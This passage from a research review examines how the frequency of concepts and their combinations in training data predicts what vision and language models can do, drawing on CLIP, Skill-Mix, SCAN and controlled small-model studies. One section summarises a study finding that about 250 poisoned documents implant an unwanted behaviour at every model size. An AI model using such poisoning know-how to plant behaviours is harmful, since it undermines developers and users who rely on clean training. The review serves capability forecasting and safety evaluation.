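Udandarao and colleagues tested whether models do well on common concepts only because the training data contain near copies of the test pictures. They removed the 50 million pictures most similar to the tests from a dataset of 200 million. A model trained on the rest scored much lower, but its performance on a concept still rose with the logarithm of the number of times the concept appeared in the training data. They found the same relationship in models trained on 30 million computer-generated pictures and captions, whose mix of concepts was very different from the web's, so a quirk of web data is unlikely to explain it.

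These controls don't rule out that rare concepts are inherently harder to recognize. The researchers built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including the tropical kingbird, the wormsnake and eggnog, and tried it on 40 CLIP models. Accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. But a kingbird is hard to tell from similar birds no matter how many pictures a model has seen. The gap also seemed to be narrowing in more capable models, so rarity doesn't lower accuracy by a fixed amount.

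The lines are averages over groups of concepts with similar counts, so a forecaster should expect a larger error for any single concept. For image generators, the main results use an automated score of how attractive the pictures look, which is a poor test of whether a generator can draw a given concept. The researchers report similar trends for human ratings and for how well the pictures match the request.

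### Likely and unlikely answers

Frequency can also affect which answers a model gets right within a single task. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted this from the way language models learn. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an output given an input is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output).

The second factor is how likely the output is as a piece of text, regardless of the question. It shouldn't matter when only one answer fits. But when a model is unsure which answer fits, it gives some weight to several, and the second factor then makes it more likely to output the most ordinary one.

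The researchers tested the prediction with shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The likely answers were sentences from news articles. For the unlikely ones, they replaced some of the words with improbable ones and shuffled the result, producing sentences such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" OpenAI's GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences correctly and 13% of the unlikely ones. Some of its answers were fluent but wrong, such as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" for "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning."

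The pattern also appeared in tasks other than ciphers. GPT-4 reversed the order of a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was unlikely. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when there were 30 and 17% when there were 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. Accuracy also depended on how common the task itself was. GPT-4 translated sentences into the usual form of Pig Latin with 42% accuracy and into a rare variant with 23%.

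This effect differs from the ones that corpus counts measure, because an answer can be likely without having occurred in the training data. A new paragraph of fluent textbook prose can be a likely output, while an arbitrary string of digits is an unlikely one. A harmful explanation in ordinary language should therefore be easier for a model to produce than a harmful specification full of exact values, even if neither appears in the training data.

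McCoy and colleagues claimed only that unlikely answers are harder for a model to produce, not that they are impossible, and they used simple prompts. The 13% therefore does not estimate what GPT-4 could do with serious elicitation.

Training models to reason before they answer has weakened the effect. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of the tests on a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first model of this kind, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* The model's accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. But on five tasks it did about equally well on the common and rare variants, while earlier models had often done much worse on the rare ones.

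The difference between common and rare tasks returned when the researchers made the problems harder. For example, when every word on the list began with the same letter, o1 was worse at reverse alphabetical order than at alphabetical order. Rarity can also increase the amount of reasoning a model uses, even when it barely affects accuracy. When forming acronyms, o1 was almost as accurate with the second letters of words as with the first letters (99.9% against 100%), but it used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters.

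Models without this training still did poorly on ciphers. In the 2025 paper *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, GPT-4o scored at most 36% on ordinary text with a shift of 12, and a small Llama 3.1 model from Meta scored zero. In one example, GPT-4o decoded a message correctly after writing out the letter substitutions, but failed to encode one when it answered immediately.

The o1 preview is over two years old and much weaker than current models, so its scores can't establish how strongly the effect persists today. Measuring this requires problems on which current models still make mistakes, because accuracy can't reveal a frequency effect when every answer is right.

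### Tracing answers to facts and procedures

In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) tested whether models do better on a task when their training data contain more related text. They separately tested whether the models' preferences among possible answers follow the frequencies in that text, which is a sign of memorization. A simple correlation does not distinguish these two effects. To measure both, they counted how often related phrases from a question and its answer, such as a Spanish phrase and its English translation, occurred in the same document of the Pile, and they tested the Pythia models, which were trained on that collection.

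| Task | Scores of the larger models as the count rises | Match between the models' probabilities and the counts |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | Rise | Correlation above 0.35, stronger in larger models |
| Exam questions that mainly need knowledge | Rise | Correlation above 0.25, weaker in larger models |
| Translation | Rise | Not statistically significant |
| School math problems | Rise, but unevenly | Not statistically significant |

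Translation is the most interesting case for a forecaster. Translations were better when the training data contained more related text, but the models didn't reproduce the frequencies in that text. Larger models also produced more phrase pairs that had never occurred together in any training document. Counts can therefore help to predict an ability even when a model doesn't acquire it by repetition, and a correlation with frequency doesn't prove memorization.

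The evidence on math is weaker. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems, so Wang and colleagues had to score how closely the models' written steps resembled a correct solution.

Even answering trivia questions may involve more than repeating phrases from the training data. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) followed the Pythia models through pretraining. The models' probabilities matched the phrase statistics of their training data, the Pile, more and more closely until the match peaked, then leveled off or fell slightly. Most of the improvement on trivia questions came after that peak. However, about 89% of the matching phrases were at most five tokens long, so this result concerns short-range patterns and does not show how the models store whole facts.

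Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced models' answers back to the training documents that influenced them. Two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, each answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple math questions. The researchers ranked 5 million documents by their influence on the answers. The ideal test of influence would remove one document, retrain the model and measure how much less probable its answer became. Nobody can do that for millions of documents, so they used *influence functions*, which estimate the change from how training on the document and on the answer would each change the model's weights.

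For the smaller model, the answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions, but for only 7% of the math questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and 0%. Many of the documents that gave a factual answer were in languages such as Spanish or Portuguese, so an English phrase search would have missed them.

For math questions, the influential documents often showed how to solve that type of problem. In 20 of the questions, the models had to find the slope of a line through two points. Documents that explained the method, in code or formulas, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of these questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, as one would expect if the models had learned a reusable procedure.

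The 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data, so they could have excluded rare but influential documents containing the answers. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely because, for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found answers to individual steps in the sample, but not in its most influential documents. A more serious limitation is that they chose problems the models could already solve at least 80% of the time, and harder reasoning may depend on the data differently.

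If their interpretation is right, a forecaster should search for worked methods rather than finished answers, and should expect some of the useful material to be off topic. For example, in the training experiments in *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), models that began with abstract, structured data learned more from the ordinary text, code or mathematics that followed. A search by topic would not have identified the abstract data as relevant.

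### Unpublished data, later training and missing combinations

Outside evaluators often can't count how often a concept appears in a model's training data, because the developer hasn't released the data. Barmina and colleagues had to leave out most models with downloadable weights for this reason. Evaluators can instead count in a public text collection. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each trivia question in five public collections, and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the collections' counts. Counts from a public collection are therefore a reasonable substitute when the facts are widely published, but they may be a poor one for a model trained on licensed books, private code or text that other models generated.

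The developer can search its own pretraining data, but these searches leave out post-training. Ruis and colleagues excluded post-training partly because earlier research suggested that it mainly strengthens abilities the model already has. That assumption is riskier for models like o1, which learn to reason by trial and error. Such a model can practice a procedure thousands of times even if only a few pretraining documents contain it, so its real exposure would be much higher than the pretraining count. This could explain o1's strong performance on rare variants of common tasks, although OpenAI hasn't published enough about its training to confirm this.

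Common combinations have common components, so the frequency and composition views both predict higher scores on them, and even complete counts would not settle which view is right. Unseen combinations of common components would distinguish the views, but the counting studies contain few of them. Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions with no relevant documents because these were probably linking errors. Razeghi and colleagues used only numbers among the 200 most frequent. Udandarao and colleagues mostly counted single objects rather than combinations. Researchers therefore have to look for unseen combinations deliberately, as Wiedemer and colleagues did with CLIP.

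## Tests of trained models on combinations missing from their data

To test CLIP on unseen combinations, Wiedemer and colleagues took two standard collections of captioned photographs and kept the samples whose objects each occur in a model's training data but never all together. In the text-to-image version, CLIP receives a caption, ranks every photograph in the collection by how well it matches, and succeeds if the right one is in the top ten. In the image-to-text version, CLIP receives a photograph and has to find its caption.

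A combination missing from one training dataset may occur in another, so the researchers selected unseen combinations separately for each of five datasets, which ranged from 3 million to 400 million pictures. Between 17% and 44% of the text-to-image samples had unseen combinations, compared with 89% to 98% of the image-to-text samples. The researchers attributed this difference to background objects, which captions mention inconsistently. A photograph of a kitchen may show a dozen objects, and few other pictures will show all twelve, so being "unseen" is a much weaker sign of novelty in the image-to-text test.

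On the text-to-image test, CLIP did about as well on unseen combinations as on seen ones. The gap between the two was slightly larger on the image-to-text test, but scores were still high. This held for models of different sizes and designs, including one trained on computer-generated pictures.

### Averaging the counts of the parts

Wiedemer and colleagues predicted success from the *geometric mean* of the objects' separate counts. For n objects, this is

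(f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n).

For a cow in a bathrobe, the geometric mean is √(300,000 × 20,000), or about 77,000, even though the training data contains no pictures of that combination. CLIP's success rose steadily with this mean for both seen and unseen combinations, until the best models had nearly perfect scores.

The researchers chose the formula because they assumed that CLIP understands each object independently. A simple search engine could find the pictures with cows and then keep those that also contain a bathrobe. The search succeeds only if both steps succeed, so its success rate is the product of their success rates.

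They concluded that the rarest objects are the bottleneck, which only partly follows from their formula. Suppose one object appears in 1,000,000 pictures and the other in 100. The geometric mean is √(1,000,000 × 100), or 10,000, so the formula predicts the same success as for two objects with 10,000 pictures each. If the rarest object were a strict bottleneck, a model would do no better on the first pair than on two objects with 100 pictures each.

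The formula does support a weaker claim, that extra pictures of the rarer object help more than extra pictures of the common one. Adding 900 pictures of the rarer object would raise its count tenfold and the mean to about 32,000. The same increase would take nine million more pictures of the common object. The weaker claim is enough to justify the researchers' advice to balance the objects in a dataset.

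Multiplying success rates gives a result between the two. Suppose success on a single object rises by 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase in its count, in line with the log-linear pattern from the counting studies, so that it is 30% at a count of 100, 60% at 10,000 and 90% at 1,000,000. The predicted success rate is then 27% (0.9 × 0.3) for the unequal pair, with counts of 1,000,000 and 100, compared with 36% for the pair with 10,000 each and 9% for a pair with 100 each. Wiedemer and colleagues report results only for the geometric mean, so the bottleneck is their interpretation of the formula and was not measured separately. Comparing equal and unequal pairs that have the same geometric mean would test it.

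The choice of formula affects forecasts about data filtering. If a filter removes 99 of the 100 pictures of the rare object, the lowest count falls by a factor of 100, but the geometric mean falls only by a factor of 10, from 10,000 to 1,000. A forecaster who uses the lowest count will therefore expect the filter to protect more. Until someone has compared the formulas, the geometric mean is the more cautious choice.

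### What retrieval leaves out

The study covers only tangible objects, because actions and styles are harder to tag reliably. It also ignores relations between objects, so "a dog chasing a man" and "a man chasing a dog" count as the same combination. CLIP can often find the right photograph just by recognizing the objects in it, whereas an image generator has to show how they fit together, such as how a bathrobe hangs on a cow. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) tested generators on held-out combinations of visual skills and found that the number of distinct combinations in training mattered more than the size of the dataset.

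Even for recognition, the counts of single objects don't tell the whole story. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured how strongly two concepts a and b are associated, using *pointwise mutual information*:

log [p(a and b) / (p(a) × p(b))].

Here p is the probability that a concept or pair occurs in a caption. The measure is zero when a pair occurs as often as expected by chance. In the invented dataset, the number of pictures expected by chance to have both a cow and a bathrobe is 60, so the measure would be positive if there were 600 and negative if there were 6.

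Qu and Xie generated 200,000 pictures, each containing an object for CLIP to name and at least one other thing. Some of the pairs never occurred together in CLIP's training data. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of pairs most weakly associated in that data than for the 5% most strongly associated. The gap was almost as large in the largest of four models (13.4 points) as in the smallest (14.8). The image generator may have drawn unusual pairs badly, which would exaggerate the effect. But accuracy also fell, by up to 10 points, when they pasted a small picture of something weakly associated with the object into a real photograph.

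The two studies are compatible because they tested CLIP differently. Wiedemer and colleagues gave it a full caption and ten chances, whereas Qu and Xie required it to name one object while another could mislead it. CLIP still recognized many objects alongside others they rarely appear with. A forecast based on the counts of the parts should therefore predict lower performance when the parts seldom occur together, as is often the case for the components of harmful outputs.

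### Skill-Mix

A text search can't reliably find every passage that combines a metaphor with a logical fallacy, whereas an image tagger can find objects such as bathrobes. In *SKILL-MIX*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) avoided the search by choosing combinations at random and calculating how many of them the training data could contain.

The test uses 101 language skills that appear on Wikipedia and 100 fairly uncommon topics, such as sewing and dueling. A model has to illustrate k randomly chosen skills on a random topic in at most k − 1 sentences. In one example with four skills, GPT-4 wrote as a boastful duelist who called the duel "this dance with steel" (a metaphor), compared their certain victory to an object falling (everyday physics), reasoned that they must be nimble because most duelists of their reputation are (a statistical syllogism), and said that only uneven ground could defeat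 them (self-serving bias). GPT-4 used four sentences instead of three, but corrected this when asked to check its answer.

A text earned full marks if it showed every skill, stayed on topic, made sense and was short enough. Each model had three attempts at each combination, and only the best one counted. A language model graded the texts, and sometimes it was the same model that had written them.

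To calculate how many combinations the training data could contain, let p_s be the average share of passages that show a given skill, p_t the average share on a given topic, and L the number of sentences in the data. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of passages with k particular skills on a particular topic is at most

p_s^k × p_t × L.

Yu and colleagues estimated these values from RedPajama, a public collection of 1.2 trillion tokens, by having GPT-4 label thousands of random three-sentence passages. They first dropped 17 skills that were each present in at least 5% of passages. The remaining skills had an average share of at most 1.44%, and the topics at most 0.22%. The collection has fewer than 50 billion sentences. For five skills, the bound is therefore

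0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000 ≈ 0.068.

If there are only 0.068 passages per combination, at most 6.8% of the combinations can be in the data, because each one that occurs needs at least one passage. GPT-4 earned full marks on 12%. Even if it had seen that 6.8% and succeeded on every one, at least 5.2 percentage points must have come from unseen combinations.

| Skills (k) | Expected passages per combination, at most | Share of combinations that could be in the data | GPT-4's full marks | Share of its successes that must be unseen |
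|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.7 | 100% | 48% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.068 | 6.8% | 12% | About 40% |
| 6 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 8% | About 99% |

GPT-4's lowest score in the table is the best evidence that it combined skills in ways missing from its training data. Its highest score, with four skills, is not evidence of this, because the data could contain every combination of four skills.

### How far the bound can stretch

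The result for five skills is fragile. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training data, so RedPajama is only a stand-in. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) recalculated the bound for two trillion tokens as 11%, almost equal to GPT-4's 12%, and noted that GPT-4 may have been trained on more. Yu and colleagues also used a small sample, at most 100 combinations for each k, so a score of 12% is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 7%.

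Many more combinations of six skills could be missing from the training data. The data would need nearly 100 trillion tokens of similar text before it could contain 8% of all six-skill combinations.

The weakest assumption is that skills occur independently, since Yu and colleagues checked this only for pairs of skills. Skills may cluster in the same kinds of writing, such as debates and advertisements. If clustering made sets of five skills 1.8 times as common as independence predicts, the data could account for all of GPT-4's successes with five. To account for its successes with six, sets of six would have to be about 80 times as common as predicted.

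Grading adds some uncertainty too. GPT-4 graded its own texts, and Yu and colleagues found that models tend to give higher grades to models from their own family. Human graders' scores differed more from each other than their average did from GPT-4's.

The bound doesn't apply to newer models without new estimates. Developers now train on large amounts of text written by other models, and could deliberately fill it with examples that combine skills. Doubling the average frequency of skills multiplies the bound for six skills by 64 (2⁶), raising it from 0.1% to about 6%.

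Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B, a small model from Meta, on about 14,000 short texts by GPT-4, each showing one to three skills. They then tested it on combinations of skills that those texts had shown only one at a time. The share of its answers that earned full marks rose from 4% to 37% with three skills and from 1% to 9% with four, although no training text combined more than three. Training only on single skills left the three-skill score at 5%, so the model had lacked practice in combining skills rather than the skills themselves. Modest further training can therefore make a low score on combinations out of date.

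Researchers still use Skill-Mix. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) tested a small Llama 3.2 model on its ten public skills, with GPT-5 as the grader. *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on 300 purpose-built tasks of two to ten steps, in which each step needs a different skill and depends on earlier answers. For example, a model might derive a mathematical result and then use it to plan a schedule. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 75.0% on single-skill questions to 70.7% on these steps, GPT-5.5's from 72.8% to 68.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 81.7% to 76.3%. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini lost a third of its accuracy, falling from 29.9% to 19.9%. Even for the top three models, which more capable ones have since replaced, most of the difficulty was in the individual skills. The paper did not check the combinations against training data, so its results show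 how much accuracy falls when models combine skills, not how well they handle unseen combinations.

### When is a combination really missing?

The full combination in a Skill-Mix text can be missing from the training data even when the data contain many similar texts. If the topic is ignored, Yu and colleagues' estimates allow for about 31 training passages that combine the average set of five skills, and about ten million that combine the average pair. GPT-4 may therefore have seen all five skills together in a passage about another topic. Wiedemer and colleagues likewise required only that the full set of objects in a photograph never appear together in the training data. A picture of a dog, a ball and a sofa counts as unseen if no training picture contains all three, even if each pair appears in thousands.

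Searches for exact text miss even more. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained language models and collected 50-token sequences that the models could complete word for word when given the first half. They deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still complete about 40% of the sequences. Near-duplicates or shorter fragments of some sequences remained in the data, and other sequences followed simple patterns such as counting. A stricter filter that also removed partial matches reduced the figure to about 1%.

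Paraphrased test problems are harder to remove from training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all the post-training data and 1% of the pretraining data of Olmo 3, an open model, for *semantic duplicates*. They define these as training examples that are worded differently from a test problem but would teach a model to solve it. They found duplicates for every problem in one programming test and for 76% of the problems in a harder one. None of the standard methods for removing test problems caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

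The duplicates can also inflate scores on problems that have none. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the problems in a reasoning test, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. Training on the most similar passages that were not duplicates barely changed accuracy. Scores on a related test stayed flat, although Olmo 3 was close to guessing on it. A model can thus do well on unseen problems because it has learned the style of a particular test, so its scores are weaker evidence of composition than they seem.

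Near-matches in the training data weaken the evidence that models can combine parts in new ways. They also give a safety evaluator less assurance from a search that doesn't find a harmful output, because the model could adapt a paraphrase that the search missed. The harm to a victim is the same whether the model adapts a paraphrase or combines separate parts.

How much an absence means also depends on which examples the forecaster counts as seen. If only exact copies count, almost everything a model writes is new, and the composition view is true by definition. No result could contradict the frequency view if any loosely related example counts, because nothing would then be new. A fair test therefore has to fix the definition in advance. For a cow in a bathrobe, a forecaster could separately count pictures of cows in bathrobes, cows in any garment, other animals in bathrobes, and pictures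 that contain both a cow and a bathrobe. An image generator trained on thousands of pictures of dogs in bathrobes has to generalize much less than one whose training pictures show bathrobes only on hooks.

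## Small models trained with controlled frequencies and combinations

When researchers study models trained on real data, they can rarely rule out that their search of the data missed near-matches, or that rare things are harder than common ones. They can avoid both problems by writing the training data themselves and training a small model on it from scratch. They can then make a fact ten times as common without making it easier, or leave out a combination and know that no paraphrase of it remains. These experiments are less realistic, because the models are far smaller than commercial ones and most of them learn about invented people, one-line commands or colored shapes.

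### A share below which models learn almost nothing

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied frequency in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* by training models on web text mixed with biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, all chosen at random, in sentences whose order and wording changed each time. The researchers then had the models complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is." Nothing about her name suggests the answer, St. Louis, so a model can do better than guess only if it has learned the fact.

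A model with 410 million parameters was trained on a mixture of text that included 1.28 million biographies. Its accuracy was near zero when the biographies made up 30% of the text or less, and about 80% when they made up 40%. A model with 70 million parameters, trained with 320,000 biographies, stayed near zero up to a share of 25% and improved steadily only above 30%. These results are relevant to rare facts because 30% of the text, divided among 1.28 million biographies, leaves each one with about one token in every four million.

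To test whether models with low shares had simply seen each biography too few times, the researchers trained the 70-million-parameter model 16 times longer at a share of 20%. Accuracy was still near zero after it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. The larger model learned most of the biographies after about 100 exposures to each at a share of 40%, but almost none after about 200 exposures at a share of 20%. A forecaster who knew only the number of exposures would have ranked these two runs in the wrong order.

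Models may still be able to learn at low shares, but they need disproportionately more training. As the share fell from 80% to 40%, the training needed to reach a given accuracy grew in inverse proportion to the share, as expected if only exposure mattered. Below 40%, it grew much faster. At 25%, it was more than 2.9 times the amount extrapolated from a power law fitted to the higher shares.

Gu and colleagues explain the jump by comparing the model to someone packing a knapsack. A model has limited capacity and minimizes its total loss by using that capacity where it prevents the most error. The value of storing a fact depends on how often it comes up, which is the same for every biography. The value of learning more about web text starts high and declines as the model learns the most useful patterns. The model stores no biographies until the next web pattern is worth less than a biography,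 and then it stores biographies until it has them all.

This argument also predicts how the threshold depends on model size. Suppose that the loss on web text falls with model size M as C + A × M^(−α), where C, A and α are constants. The benefit of a little more capacity for web text is then proportional to M^(−(α+1)), and a fact is worth storing only if its frequency in the whole mixture exceeds a threshold that falls at the same rate:

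f_threshold ∝ 1 / M^(α+1).

The researchers estimated α at 0.283 from the loss on web text, which gives a predicted exponent of 1.283. They measured an exponent of 1.152 when they trained models of different sizes on biographies of varying frequency. A model ten times larger should therefore learn facts 14 times rarer by the measured exponent, or 19 times rarer by the predicted one. If the measured trend held over a hundredfold increase in size, the threshold would fall by a factor of about 200.

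A large model may therefore learn material that a small one did not. If a small model learns nothing from the little dangerous material in its training data, the same share could still be well above the threshold for the full-sized model. Gu and colleagues warn that small stand-in models may reveal little or nothing about how well larger ones will learn from a small domain. They also looked for the threshold in three families of real models, using Wikipedia page views as a rough substitute for frequency. Larger models could generally learn less popular facts, though the threshold fell at different rates in different families.

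The 410-million-parameter model learned more biographies when the researchers removed many of them from the training data. When they kept about 56% of the biographies, accuracy on the full set rose from near zero to about 40%, because each remaining biography appeared more often. The biographies' total share of the text was no higher than levels that had failed before. When the researchers kept 62.5%, each biography was still too rare, and accuracy stayed near zero. A topic's total share of the data can therefore mislead a forecaster. A model may learn a few facts that are repeated often, yet learn almost nothing from a large collection of facts with the same total share.

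The smooth curves in the counting studies can be consistent with these jumps, because an average over many separate thresholds looks smooth, as in the quantization model. Gu and colleagues expect sharp jumps to be less visible in real data, where facts differ in difficulty. They also found similar jumps when models learned to calculate the slope of a line, so the effect isn't limited to facts.

### When a fixed number of documents is enough

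In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included a fixed number of documents designed to implant an unwanted behavior. Success depended on the number of these documents rather than their share of the training text. At every size, 250 documents were enough to implant the behavior but 100 were not, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much other text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so someone forecasting from the share alone would have expected a much weaker effect in the largest model.

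This result is consistent with the knapsack argument. All 250 documents taught the same simple behavior, so it accounted for about one token in 600,000 even in the largest model's data. In the biography experiment, the 410-million-parameter model succeeded when each person accounted for about one token in three million. The implanted behavior was about five times as common as a biography that a model some 30 times smaller could learn. Storing it was probably worth the capacity at every model size, so the models only needed enough examples to learn it.

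The power law supports the same conclusion. Souly and colleagues increased the training text in proportion to model size. If the threshold share falls by a factor of 14 to 19 when model size and training text both grow tenfold, the number of documents needed should fall slightly. They also trained their two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text and got similar results. This suggests that the threshold depends on the number of documents rather than their share of the text, although the amount of text varied only fourfold.

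A forecaster therefore has to ask whether a model will see something often enough to learn it, and whether it is common enough in the training data to be worth the model's capacity. The second condition is easier to meet with a large model. The choice between measuring something's share of the data and counting its examples also matters when developers filter unsafe images.

### A verb that appeared only by itself

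Experiments with controlled data can also show whether seeing components often is enough for a model to learn to combine them. For the SCAN tests, Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time, to translate commands into actions (*Generalization without Systematicity*, 2017). "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" becomes a left turn followed by JUMP. The language's 13 words form 20,910 commands.

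When the researchers picked the training commands at random, the networks combined words well. After training on 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. One network scored about 93% after training on 4% of the commands, 54% after 2%, and 5% after 1%.

They then removed every longer command containing "jump" from training. The networks were still trained on "jump" by itself, and on "walk," "run" and "look" in every kind of command. A person who understands "walk twice" and "jump" has no trouble with "jump twice," but the best network got only 1.2% of the removed commands right. The researchers had repeated "jump" until it made up about 10% of all training examples, so the word's rarity did not cause the failure.

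The same test with "turn left" gave a very different result, 90.3%. The training data included "turn left" only by itself, but it included the action many times, because commands such as "walk left" also begin with a left turn. For "jump," neither the word nor the action occurred in any longer example. Adding eight different longer commands with "jump" to the training data raised accuracy on the remaining ones to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%, which thousands of repetitions of "jump" by itself had not achieved.

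Training data can also lack a way of joining words, rather than a single word. In *Rearranging the Familiar*, Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) used the command "jump around right," which means turning in a full circle to the right and jumping at each turn. A network that had seen "around right" with the other three verbs got 98% of commands containing "jump around right" correct. Another network had seen "around left" and "right" many times but never "around right," and it got only 2.5% of commands containing "around right" correct. Seeing "around right" with just one verb in training was enough to bring accuracy on "jump around right" close to perfect.

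*Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct response to SCAN, argued that its tests do not necessarily require strong generalization. The failures are harder to dismiss, at least for these networks, because the rules were simple and the training data illustrated all of them.

### Practice in combining

Six years later, the same researchers largely solved the "jump" problem by changing the training. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) used an ordinary transformer, the design behind most language models. In each round of training, the network saw a few examples of a new made-up language with a small set of rules, then had to answer a question that combined the words in a new way. Because the meanings changed from round to round, the network couldn't rely on memorizing them and had to work out each time what the words meant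 and how to combine them. Researchers call this kind of training *meta-learning*, or learning how to learn.

The researchers compared the network with 25 people who studied 14 examples in such a language and then followed ten new instructions. The people gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time. The most systematic of ten trained networks did so 82.4% of the time when the researchers sampled its answers at random, and every time when they took its most probable answer. A similar network had an error rate below 1% on the SCAN tests that involve new words and word combinations, including the "jump" test.

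These tests did not cover new sentence structures, and Goodale and Mascarenhas later found that the network struggled when the rules went slightly beyond its training range. But given this result, a neural network that can't combine "jump" with "twice" may lack practice in combining words rather than the capacity to do it. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a similar gain from meta-learning. Its network correctly handled color-animal pairs that were missing from its study examples.

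Zhao and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a language model on short texts. Developers can also provide this kind of practice through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

### Why combinations appear late and suddenly

Okawa and Lubana studied how image generators combine three properties: shape (circle or triangle), color (red or blue) and size (large or small). These make eight combinations. They trained a model on a large red circle and the three combinations that differ from it in one property (a large red triangle, a large blue circle and a small red circle). These four show both values of each property, which is everything needed to draw the other four.

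The model learned those combinations in order of their distance from the training data. After about 20 passes through the data, it could draw blue shapes that differed from some training picture in only one property. The small blue triangle differs from every training picture in at least two properties, and the model learned to draw it suddenly, after about 40 passes. Color delayed this, because three of the four training combinations were red. The researchers found a partly similar order in a test with photographs of celebrities, using gender, hair color and smiling as the properties.

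They explain the delay with a simple formula. Suppose a model has the same chance p of learning each of n skills in any period of training, and never forgets one. After t periods, the chance that it has learned all of them is

(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

If p is 10%, the chance of having learned one particular skill is 65% after ten periods, 88% after 20 and 99% after 40. For a task that needs eight such skills, the chances are 3%, 35% and 89%. An evaluator who tracked only the full task would have little warning at period ten, but one who tracked the components would see that most had already been learned. The waiting time grows only with the logarithm of n, so a model that keeps learning components could gain many combinations in quick succession.

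Okawa and Lubana also varied the number of training examples of one combination from 0 to 300. The model needed only about ten large blue circles to learn to change colors, but it learned to draw triangles only after the number of examples passed a threshold. They suggest that a developer may be able to keep an image generator from learning a harmful concept with an imperfect filter, as long as it leaves fewer examples than the threshold.

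That would be good news for developers, but the threshold is hard to rely on. Gu and colleagues' results suggest it depends on model size, and developers can't infer the right number for a commercial image generator from the eight shapes. Okawa and Lubana caution against applying their observations directly to large models.

### Coverage against repetition

With a fixed number of training pictures, a developer can show a model a few combinations many times or many combinations a few times. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) tested the effect of this choice on image classifiers that had to name two properties of a picture, such as a digit and its color.

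In a basic version, each property had three values, and each value occurred in two combinations during training. The classifiers were nearly perfect on the combinations they had seen, but their accuracy at naming digits fell by about 78% on the others. In a sparser version, with only one combination per value, accuracy still fell by 60% to 80% even with four times as many training pictures. The researchers used the test results to choose the best version of each classifier, which made the test easier in one respect.

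Training on more combinations helped much more. Classifiers trained on less than 10% of the possible combinations did no better than chance on the rest. With 25% to 75% coverage, accuracy on unseen combinations reached 60% to 80%, and with higher coverage it exceeded 90% on most of the datasets.

High coverage also changed how the classifiers represented pictures internally. They came closer to representing each picture as a sum, with one list of numbers for its color and another for its shape. If v stands for such a representation, a model that worked this way for animals and garments would satisfy

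v(cow, bathrobe) = v(cow, sweater) − v(dog, sweater) + v(dog, bathrobe).

The three pictures on the right determine the one on the left, even if no cow in the training data wears a bathrobe. Uselis and colleagues proved that if the representation is perfectly additive and the lists of numbers are sufficiently independent, a model that has seen each value in two combinations can recognize it in all the others. Two large pretrained models, CLIP and DINOv2, partly had this structure, exceeding 90% on some properties but remaining far from perfect on others.

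*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi and colleagues, 2026) studies image generation rather than recognition. The researchers trained small image generators on simple pictures with controlled size, position, rotation, count, shape and color. A program generated the training pictures and measured the results without judgments from people or other models.

The main comparison used four shapes and eight colors, which make 32 combinations. Each model trained on about 15,000 pictures, divided evenly among the combinations in its training set. A drawing of a combination left out of training counted as correct only if both shape and color were right.

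| Combinations in training | Coverage | Pictures of each | Accuracy on missing combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25% | About 1,900 | 38% |
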